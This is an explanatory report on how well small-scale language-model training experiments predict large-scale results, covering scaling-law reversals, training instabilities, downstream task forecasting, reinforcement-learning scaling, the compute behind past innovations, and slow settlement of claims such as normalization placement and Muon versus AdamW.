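A design that does worse at small scale can do better at large scale if its loss falls faster as compute grows. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tay and others as evidence that recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, scale differently from Transformers. Two curves like those in the table, with different exponents and the same irreducible loss, always cross once. The fits for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, extended backwards, cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest compute used in the fits. Below that point, the LSTM would have the lower loss. This crossing is harmless because nobody trains useful language models with so little compute. But if two designs crossed at 10²⁰ FLOP, tests at 10¹⁸ would favor the one that does worse at larger scales.

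Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found a small reversal of this type when they changed how attention layers scale their scores. These layers score how relevant each word is to another, and normally divide the scores by the square root of a number that depends on the layer's width. Dividing by the number itself slightly lowered the loss of the smallest model they tested but raised the loss of the largest.

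Poor tuning can also make two designs appear to swap ranks at larger sizes. If design X is slightly better than design Y but much harder to tune, a researcher who tries four configurations of each at a small size will probably rank Y first. Because good settings become more common as models grow, the same four tries may find a good version of X at a larger size, and X will seem to have overtaken Y. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for normalization layers that differ in this way. The older position was harder to tune at every step of the analysis, and the share of good configurations grew only slightly with size.

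A thorough hyperparameter search at each model size removes false reversals in the designs' ranking. Small models show signs of a real reversal only if the gap between the designs narrows measurably as the models grow. Even then, researchers need larger runs to find where the curves cross, because a small error in either slope can move the estimated crossing a long way.

### Failures that appear only in large runs

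A recipe that trains a small model smoothly can make a large one diverge, so that the loss rises and the run fails. Other teams had reported two such failures in very large models, and Wortsman and colleagues set out to reproduce them in smaller models that most laboratories can afford to train.

One failure starts in the attention layers, which convert scores into weights that add up to 1. For two words with scores of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the model uses both words. If the scores grow tenfold, to 10 and 20, the weights become 0.00005 and 0.99995, and the model ignores the first word almost completely. A team at Google encountered this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters and solved it by normalizing the numbers the layer uses to compute the scores. The other failure happens near the end of training, when the raw outputs that determine the model's word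 probabilities drift to very negative values. Adding a small penalty to the loss prevents the drift.

Wortsman and colleagues produced both failures in small models by raising the learning rate. The second appeared in a 2.4-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.1. The fixes that had worked in large models also worked in small ones, and with both fixes, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

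Their experiments also show why the first problem goes unnoticed in ordinary small runs. Without the fix, the learning rate at which training fails gets lower as the model grows, so a rate well within the safe range for a small model may be too high for a large one. Researchers don't see this in ordinary tuning because they look for the best learning rate and have no reason to measure how far it is from the point of failure. To measure that margin, the team trained models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated how much worse the average result was than the best. This gap grew with model size even with the fix.

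The team also measured how attention scores grew with model size and learning rate, and extrapolated to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the larger model at that rate, it became unstable as predicted.

These tests cover slow divergence but not sudden jumps in the loss like those in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. Marin's eventual fix acted on the attention layers, so training its 8-billion-parameter model at higher learning rates might have exposed the problem, but nobody has shown this. Marin's larger trial run was stable, so size alone does not explain the failure.

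### Skills that don't follow the loss

Even a perfect forecast of the loss may give a poor forecast of what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study on 46 tests. In 18 of them, or 39 percent, the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 fell into five groups:

| Pattern | Score as the loss falls | What small experiments can do |
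|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Stays near chance, then rises steeply | Use a smoother score, which sometimes shows earlier progress |
| Inverse | Gets worse | Detect the decline, but not a later recovery |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Detect the change only if the models are large enough to reach it |
| Noisy | Improves erratically | Use more questions and repeated runs |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change | Cover a wider range of losses, in case a trend appears |

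Breakthroughs, also called emergent abilities, can occur when a task requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.5 solves the whole task 0.1 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 2.8 percent at 0.7 per step and 35 percent at 0.9. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero, even if its accuracy on each step were improving steadily. Scoring the individual steps would show the improvement. However, some abilities still appear suddenly under smoother scores, and no experiment on smaller models reliably predicts those.

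In U-shaped scaling, the score falls and then rises as models get larger. One explanation is that the test contains an easier task that medium-sized models do instead of the intended one. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which animal is not a mammal. A very small model answers at random. A larger one can identify mammals but doesn't process the word "not", so it picks a mammal and scores worse than chance. An even larger one processes the whole question correctly. A team that had tested only the first two models would predict that larger models would do even worse.

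*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on a prize competition for tasks on which larger models do worse, describes several cases in which trends among smaller models reversed at larger scale. On three of its tasks, the scores of Google's PaLM models later turned out to fall with size and then rise, though the larger PaLM models still did worse than the smallest. On a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which text given to the model contains instructions meant to divert it from its task, scores first improved with size and then fell.

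Small-scale results also depend on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tests and found different patterns on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study, which used fewer answer choices, and improved steadily in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, a problem that a better small experiment would have solved.

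Noise also limits these forecasts. Heineman and colleagues used models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would score on 30 tests. The errors tended to be larger on tests where the large model's score varied more across its last 30 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. If a score moves by two points from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast within one point is partly luck.

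The 39 percent figure applies to one set of tests and models, and the researchers expect better methods to improve it. Nicholas Lourie, who led this study, also led the later one that blames poor tuning for unreliable scaling laws. There, he and his colleagues write that forecasts of test scores are affected by the tuning problems of pretraining and by more at each later stage of training. They conclude that choosing scores carefully removes only some of the irregularity. They recommend comparing recipes by loss, which avoids the problem.

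### Changes to the training data

When two recipes use different training data, the choice of text on which to measure the loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues showed this with models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by measuring each model's loss on C4's web pages and on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama had the same relation between loss and score when loss was measured on web pages. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on web pages, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. The models and their scores were the same whichever text was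 used to measure loss.

A team can avoid this by comparing the scores directly, but the ranking of datasets in small models must then hold in large ones. Heineman and colleagues tested this with models trained on 25 datasets. For each of the 300 pairs, they checked whether the dataset that gave the better score in models of 60 to 750 million parameters also gave the better score at about 1 billion.

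The share of correct decisions depended heavily on the test. HellaSwag scores were stable but so close together that they hardly separated the datasets, while ARC Challenge scores were further apart but noisy. That share had a correlation of 0.79 with each test's ratio of spread to noise, but neither spread nor noise alone predicted it well.

Careful small experiments can therefore help with data choices. Researchers can measure this ratio on the small models they have already trained, then rely on the tests where it is highest. But Lourie and colleagues accept that better hyperparameters don't solve the problem. Heineman and colleagues' evidence on rankings also covers only models of up to about a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

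### Long reinforcement learning runs

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that the predictability of pretraining carries over to reinforcement learning, and argues that some environments have no scaling laws.

For language models, the largest test of prediction is more encouraging. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that are correct, on 1,000 problems held out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

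R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling the recipe approaches, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The team combined the best choices from its ablations into one recipe and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run. The forecast closely matched the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

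These forecasts predict the rest of a run that has already started, with the same model and data. They save much less time than pretraining forecasts based on runs with hundreds of times less compute. A team that stops halfway saves half the run and still has to start again if it changes the model.

Short runs can also lead researchers to pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches of problems often looked better early on, while larger batches learned more slowly but reached a higher ceiling. In an invented example using their formula, both batch sizes have a starting pass rate of 0.2 and a B of 1.5. The small batch has a ceiling of 0.5 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the large batch has a ceiling of 0.6 and a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours.

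| GPU-hours | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 8,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 16,000 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

On 256 chips, the 4,000 GPU-hour test takes about 16 hours and gives the wrong answer, while the 16,000 GPU-hour test takes 2.6 days. A researcher who fits the whole curve may predict the reversal, because the small batch's gains are already slowing by 4,000 GPU-hours. The team left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of its fits because including them made the fits less stable. It ran its first ablations for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some recipes became unstable beyond that point.

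The effect of a component also depended on the rest of the recipe. In the team's starting recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so an ablation at that size would have suggested dropping it, but it still helped the larger model. Similarly, replacing the rule that turns rewards into weight updates gave a much higher ceiling at first, but the older rule reached a similar ceiling in the finished recipe. This supports the view that tuning explains the difference, since the older rule was more sensitive to one of its settings, and the researchers accept that careful tuning could make it perform about as well.

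Forecasting is harder outside such a controlled series of runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models and other methods can predict training runs from their records. On reinforcement learning runs, every forecaster trained on public records did worse than assuming the reward would stay at its latest value. None of the methods gave reliable early warning of failing runs. The paper's main set of runs comes mostly from large, well-documented projects, so forecasts for ordinary runs are probably worse.

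A forecast that is accurate for one subject may also not apply to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not help it in every other subject. The researchers also made forecasts by fitting curves to the early part of training, and the accuracy of these forecasts varied with the training mixture and the subject tested.

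The number of attempts allowed can also change whether training appears to help. After training, a model often solved more mathematics problems on its first attempt but fewer when it had 1,024 attempts at each. Cheng and colleagues found that training tends to concentrate a model on fewer ways of solving a problem, so it may lose a rare method that some problems need. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. A team that measured only first attempts would have missed the loss in mathematics. Testing with more attempts would have revealed it without another training run, but would have required about a thousand times as many answers from each model.

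## How large were the experiments behind past advances?

Many techniques in today's language models were first shown to work in experiments that a single machine with eight modern GPUs could repeat in about a week. Newer techniques have taken far more compute, and published experiments account for only a small part of what developers spend on testing ideas.

### Thirty-six innovations and their compute

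The main evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which examines whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of better training methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016.

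Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of compute. Eight of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, such as ZeRO, which splits the data a training run keeps in memory across many chips. Because the trained model would come out the same, researchers can check that the method works and measure its speed in a few training steps. They get results quickly but need access to a cluster. The ZeRO experiments used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, and those for another method of parallel training used the equivalent of about 480.

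Barnett found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. In his table, 18 of the 36 used less than 10²¹ FLOP, including the nine that needed almost none. To turn that budget into time, one also needs the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. With eight H100s at 25 percent, the calculation is

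10²¹ ÷ (8 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25) ≈ 506,000 seconds ≈ 5.9 days

The calculation gives 4.2 days at 35 percent utilisation and 9.8 days at 15 percent. The table shows the results at 25 percent for some of Barnett's estimates.

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 hours |
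| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization layer | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 19 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.2 years |

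These times cover all the runs in a paper, so the wait for any one result was much shorter. If a paper used 10²³ FLOP in 100 equal runs, each run would take about six days on eight H100s, and a team with 800 of the chips could run them all at once.

Gundlach and colleagues credit two changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, with most of the historical gain in efficiency. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. A team can train a few small models to show that a new architecture beats an old one, but finding the best balance of parameters and data meant training models over a wide range of sizes.

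### Newer innovations used more

Half of the innovations would have fitted under the cap, but that figure covers 2014 to 2024, and the recent ones are much larger. Of the eight from 2024, only one used less than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Leaving out the nine negligible cases, Barnett estimates that compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled annually.

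If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP on about 1,000 H100s, which would take about 47 days at 25 percent utilisation. The trend describes how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Papers that used faster hardware also tended to use more compute in total, perhaps because people with more chips run bigger experiments.

Barnett also found that about half the innovations would have been possible with hardware no faster than eight H100s. The evidence for this is weaker, because he could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36. Of those 23, 14 (61 percent) fall within the limit. The 13 with no hardware figure include ten of the 12 innovations that used the most compute, and nine of those ten would have taken more than a year on eight H100s. If those nine used faster hardware, the share within the limit drops to 44 percent.

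### What the count leaves out

Barnett names several limits of his method. Most lead him to underestimate the compute behind an innovation, but some lead to overestimates.

| Limit | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Papers report successes and leave out failed attempts and early exploration | Too low |
| Other teams often test an innovation at larger scale in later papers | Too low |
| Each innovation builds on earlier research | Too low |
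| Closed laboratories don't publish their methods | Probably too low, since these laboratories often work at the largest scales |
| The list covers only pretraining | Probably too high for AI research as a whole, because post-training has generally used less compute |
| Researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it | Too high as an estimate of what an innovation required |
| Developers tend to cite their own work | Probably too high, because four of the five DeepSeek innovations on the list used more than 8 × 10²² FLOP |

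Failed attempts could easily be the largest omission. Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dean and a co-inventor of the Transformer, includes a half-joking estimate that even an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2 percent chance of working. At that rate, a team would test 50 ideas on average for each success. Fifty tests as large as the Transformer paper's would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 12 days on eight H100s, though each test would still take under six hours.

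The limit on post-training may already matter less than it did when Barnett wrote. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about what the largest item on Barnett's list would need on H100s at 25 percent utilisation.

### Where development compute goes

Experiments and other development work cost far more in compute than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, using figures that OpenAI showed investors and journalists later reported. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute. It also reported a $1 billion charge for research compute, part of a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion on research and development.

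Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2.25 per chip per hour would cost about $390 million. Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million. This excludes derisking runs, which therefore count towards the other 90 percent.

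The investor figures included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimated, they would account for only about a fifth of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

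| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

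These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than one spent on final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30 percent utilisation and everything else achieved 15 percent, the final runs' share would rise from 9.6 percent of spending to about 17.5 percent of FLOP, still a small minority. The remainder includes experiments, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released.

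The compute for a final run can be a poor guide to how much work went into a model. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

### How small experiments add up

A typical experiment can be small even when experiments as a whole use a lot of compute. The 36 innovations on Barnett's list add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 11 largest account for 98 percent of that total, and the 18 smallest for less than 0.2 percent.

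The published experiments behind all 36 innovations would cost about $3.3 million on H100s, assuming 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour. OpenAI spent more than a thousand times as much in 2024, roughly $4.5 billion, on research and development compute other than final training runs. Barnett's list leaves out much of what that money paid for, including failures, repeated runs, hyperparameter searches, and large tests of methods that already worked in small models.

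An invented laboratory shows how the spending could divide. Its final run uses one unit of compute.

| Stage | Runs | Size of each, compared with the final run | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 3,000 | 1/1,000 | 3 units |
| Medium tests | 150 | 1/50 | 3 units |
| Large trial runs | 12 | 1/4 | 3 units |
| Final run | 1 | 1 | 1 unit |

The final run takes 10 percent of the compute, close to OpenAI's share in 2024. The 3,000 small tests make up about 95 percent of the runs but use half as much compute as the 162 medium and large trials.

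### From small tests to large ones

Dean described this kind of progression in the interview with Patel. Researchers at Google look at many ideas, keep those that work at small scale, check them at medium scale, and then move them into larger experiments. The survivors go into the recipe for the final model. He recommended testing 100,000 ideas on a problem a thousandth of the full size. Those tests would use as much compute as 100 final runs. A company with OpenAI's 2024 ratio could run about 9,400 of them if it ran no larger tests.

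Shazeer's ideal for a small test is to have an idea in the morning, write the code that day, and get the first results within a day. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, and that large experiments lose little time to bugs because teams usually remove them at small scale first.

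Ideas that work separately can then be hard to combine. Shazeer said that improvements fail to work well together about half the time. Dean gave the example that a better way of handling video might interfere with a better way of updating the weights. A team therefore has to test promising changes together as well as separately, and a paper that introduces one innovation would not normally include the combined tests.

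At the largest scale, researchers have only one run to learn from, which Shazeer called an "N = 1" experiment. He said the way to learn from it is to put very good people in a room to work out why the model is or isn't working.

Running an experiment at that scale also becomes a separate task. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about their work. Those who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned running them as a separate task. Two others described running experiments as a large part of their work. One of them kept a detailed spreadsheet of training jobs and had to study the scheduling software's manual to submit them.

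Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would have worked in a larger model. One researcher quoted in Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) said some new training methods had never worked on small models but do work now. Another, in the Forethought interviews, suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. That researcher's partial remedy was to look for the smallest model that still gives a useful answer for each idea. For an idea like reinforcement learning from human feedback, that model may already be too large for a quick test.

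## How long does the field take to learn whether a technique works?

A group can test an idea and publish a paper on it within months. Learning whether the technique works in general has taken two to three years in the best-documented cases, and some claims have remained unsettled for longer. A paper shows that a technique helped in one group's code, at the model sizes and settings it tried. The claim is settled when other groups independently reach the same answer and developers rely on it without testing it again.

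### Where to put the normalization layers

Researchers disagreed for nearly three years about where normalization layers belong in a Transformer. Each part of a Transformer layer computes an adjustment f(x) to its input x and adds the two together. The original design of 2017 normalizes the sum (post-norm). The alternative normalizes only what goes into f (pre-norm). With N for normalization, the outputs are

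post-norm: N(x + f(x))

pre-norm: x + f(N(x))

Post-norm models needed careful tuning, so in 2018 Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm to make training more stable. In 2019, Nguyen and Salazar found that pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation with plenty of training text. Xiong and colleagues largely settled the question in 2020 by showing mathematically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

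The difference matters because post-norm shrinks the original input at each step. If the adjustment is about as large as the input and unrelated to it, their sum is about √2 times as large as either, so post-norm divides the input by √2. A 12-layer Transformer does this 24 times, because each layer adjusts its input twice. The original input shrinks to (1/√2)²⁴, or 1/4,096, of its size, and gradients travelling back along the same path shrink equally. Pre-norm has no normalization on this path, so the signal passes through unchanged. Post-norm's problem gets worse with depth, and deep models were the expensive ones to test.

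Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer in 2026 with small models. They tried 511 post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, along with 128 pre-norm configurations at each size. A single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, so the whole comparison used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion. If every model saw 32 tokens per parameter, as in their main experiments, the comparison would take about five days on eight H100s at 25 percent utilisation.

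The five days are a little misleading, because the team knew the answer in advance. When they fitted the two scaling laws separately, post-norm seemed to win at sizes beyond those the team had tested. They discounted this distant extrapolation, partly because post-norm was harder to tune. A researcher in 2018 with the same results might have considered the question still open.

### A rule that developers adopted and then dropped

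In January 2020, Kaplan's team at OpenAI published its advice to grow parameters much faster than data. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind published the correction 26 months later, on March 29, 2022. Lourie and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM among the models that developers trained on too little text in the meantime.

The mistake lasted partly because the two rules are about equally efficient at the budgets Kaplan's team tested, as Gundlach and colleagues calculated. In 2024, two years after the correction, Porian and colleagues, and separately Pearce and Song, traced most of the disagreement to details of method. Researchers now broadly agree that parameters and data should grow together, but they still disagree about how fast the loss falls. Hoffmann's results imply that the reducible part of the loss shrinks as C^(−0.154), where C is compute, while Gundlach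 and colleagues measured C^(−0.093). Ten times more compute would cut the reducible loss by 30 percent with Hoffmann's exponent and 19 percent with Gundlach's. Differences in training text and tokenizer may explain some of the gap.

### Testing many techniques under the same conditions

A large re-test can check dozens of claims at once. In 2021, Narang and colleagues put more than 40 published Transformer modifications into one codebase and trained each with the same recipe in a model of about 220 million parameters. Only about five brought a meaningful improvement, according to *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). To check whether poor settings were to blame, Narang's team tuned one of the losing designs, but it still did worse in 23 of 25 hyperparameter sweeps.

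Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each run took about 16 hours on eight chips, so the 26 runs, including repeated seeds for three configurations, would take about 17 days in sequence on one machine. They compared average scores on 12 language tests and corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Modifications |
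|---|---|
| Better, even after the correction | 2 |
| Better only before the correction | 4 |
| No detectable difference | 7 |
| Worse only before the correction | 1 |
| Worse, even after the correction | 5 |

HybridNorm, one of the two clear winners, uses post-norm in half of each layer and raised the average score by 0.7 points. The team then used it to train a model with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers instead of 24, and all three seeds failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the instability of post-norm in deep models, which Xiong's team had described six years earlier.

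The other winner, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero. Its inventors had tested it in models of up to 340 million parameters. It ranked first at 1.2 billion parameters but sixth at 3 billion, where first place went to a combination that had ranked seventh at the smaller size. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion beat the baseline, but the team trained that baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven look better than they are. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the smallest gain was 0.9 points, more than four times the standard deviation between seeds at 1.2 billion.

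The same re-test included query-key normalization, a technique Henry and colleagues published in 2020 that keeps attention scores from growing too large. A Google team used it in 2023 to stabilize its 22-billion-parameter image model, and Marin added it halfway through its 32-billion-parameter run. Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 1.4 at 3 billion, in models that also trained stably without it. Someone who tested the technique in a small, stable model would have seen little reason to adopt it, because it mainly prevented failures in runs that few groups could afford.

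Using one recipe for every modification keeps anyone from tuning a favourite, but it penalizes designs that need different settings. Zhao and colleagues also left out part of one losing modification's original design, and the developers of another had reported its benefits in much larger models. The study's results show only that the modifications don't work as simple replacements at this size.

Whether a technique appears to work also depends on the measurement. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on the sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but cut the average test score by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend test scores for comparing changes to attention, whereas Lourie and colleagues recommend loss, so two careful groups following different advice could disagree about the same technique.

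### Races between optimizers

AlgoPerf re-tests optimizers by measuring how long each one takes to reach a fixed target on several tasks, using the same machine. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. In one category, entrants supplied a range of settings for the organizers to try, and in the other, optimizers had to work without outside tuning. Five entries beat the baseline in the tuned category, and the winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28 percent faster on average. In the other category, only the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat the baseline, by about 8 percent. No entry reached the target on every task.

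Scoring the entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight Nvidia V100s, or 5.6 years on one machine. A single entry in the tuned category needed nearly five months of machine time. The organizers could run the jobs in parallel, but few researchers have this much machine time to check other people's work.

The next round covered 13 entries that each had to use the same settings on nine tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schedule-Free AdamW won again, after its developers had fixed a bug in how it handled one type of normalization. Second place went to AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. The entrants had set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted between 8,000 and 113,000, so it had almost no effect and the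 entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version with the slow average working came twelfth, so the names on the leaderboard alone gave a misleading picture of AdEMAMix.

### Muon, adopted before the argument ended

Developers adopted the optimizer Muon much faster than researchers could agree on when it beats AdamW. Most optimizers scale the change to each weight separately, but Muon treats the changes to a whole layer as a matrix and makes them equally strong in every direction. If a change has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon sets both to 1, so the model also learns in directions where an ordinary update would barely move it.

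Muon appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how another team modified it for training large language models. In July 2025, nine months after the speedrun record, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon.

The speedrun was weak evidence for a decision of that size. Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that contestants may change the optimizer and the model's architecture together, so a gain may depend on the combination. Runs of a few minutes are also a poor guide to long ones. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Wen and colleagues in which Muon led in shorter runs, but two other optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it in longer ones.

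Muon's performance also depends on the version. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the D-Muon variant did much better than the original across the sizes of standard model it tested. The paper links the gain to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

The answer also depends on what researchers hold equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. With equal amounts of data, Muon won every main comparison. With equal training time, AdamW won on the language models, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. Jordan had estimated that they add less than 2 percent in the speedrun. Both figures can be right, because Muon's calculations take the same time however many examples each step uses, so their share of training time shrinks with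 larger batches. An efficient implementation shrinks it further.

The newest disagreement is over whether models pretrained with Muon or AdamW do better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models pretrained with AdamW do better once the pretraining data exceed a certain amount, and that larger models reach that point at fewer tokens per parameter.

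*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its experiments used 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained on eight times as much data as Hoffmann's rule recommends. After fine-tuning, the Muon models scored higher than the AdamW models on all four tests. On GSM8K, the best Muon model solved 33.8 percent of problems and the best AdamW model solved 27.8 percent. The conflicting results may be compatible if a model of this size needs even more data before AdamW overtakes Muon. Two years after Muon appeared, the published evidence therefore doesn't settle which optimizer a developer should choose for a large model.

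### What unequal tuning can do

Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the one they compare it with. The 2026 AlgoPerf results show how much this can matter. The team tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on all nine tasks. It then calculated an average speed for the best single configuration across all tasks, and another for the best configuration on each task. Dividing Muon's speed by NAdamW's gives four possible answers:

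| | NAdamW, one configuration for all tasks | NAdamW, tuned for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, one configuration for all tasks | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Muon, tuned for each task | 1.99 | 1.31 |

Tuning Muon for each task while giving NAdamW one standard configuration makes Muon look about twice as fast. Doing the reverse makes Muon look 39 percent slower. When both are tuned equally, Muon is either 31 percent faster or 6 percent slower, depending on how much tuning the user can do. The exact ratios are uncertain because some finishing times were extrapolated.

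Results also depend on implementation. The AlgoPerf leaderboard included two versions of Muon, which scored 0.28 and 0.42 out of 1. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that different hyperparameters accounted for about four-fifths of the gap. Switching software and dividing the calculation among the chips accounted for the rest.

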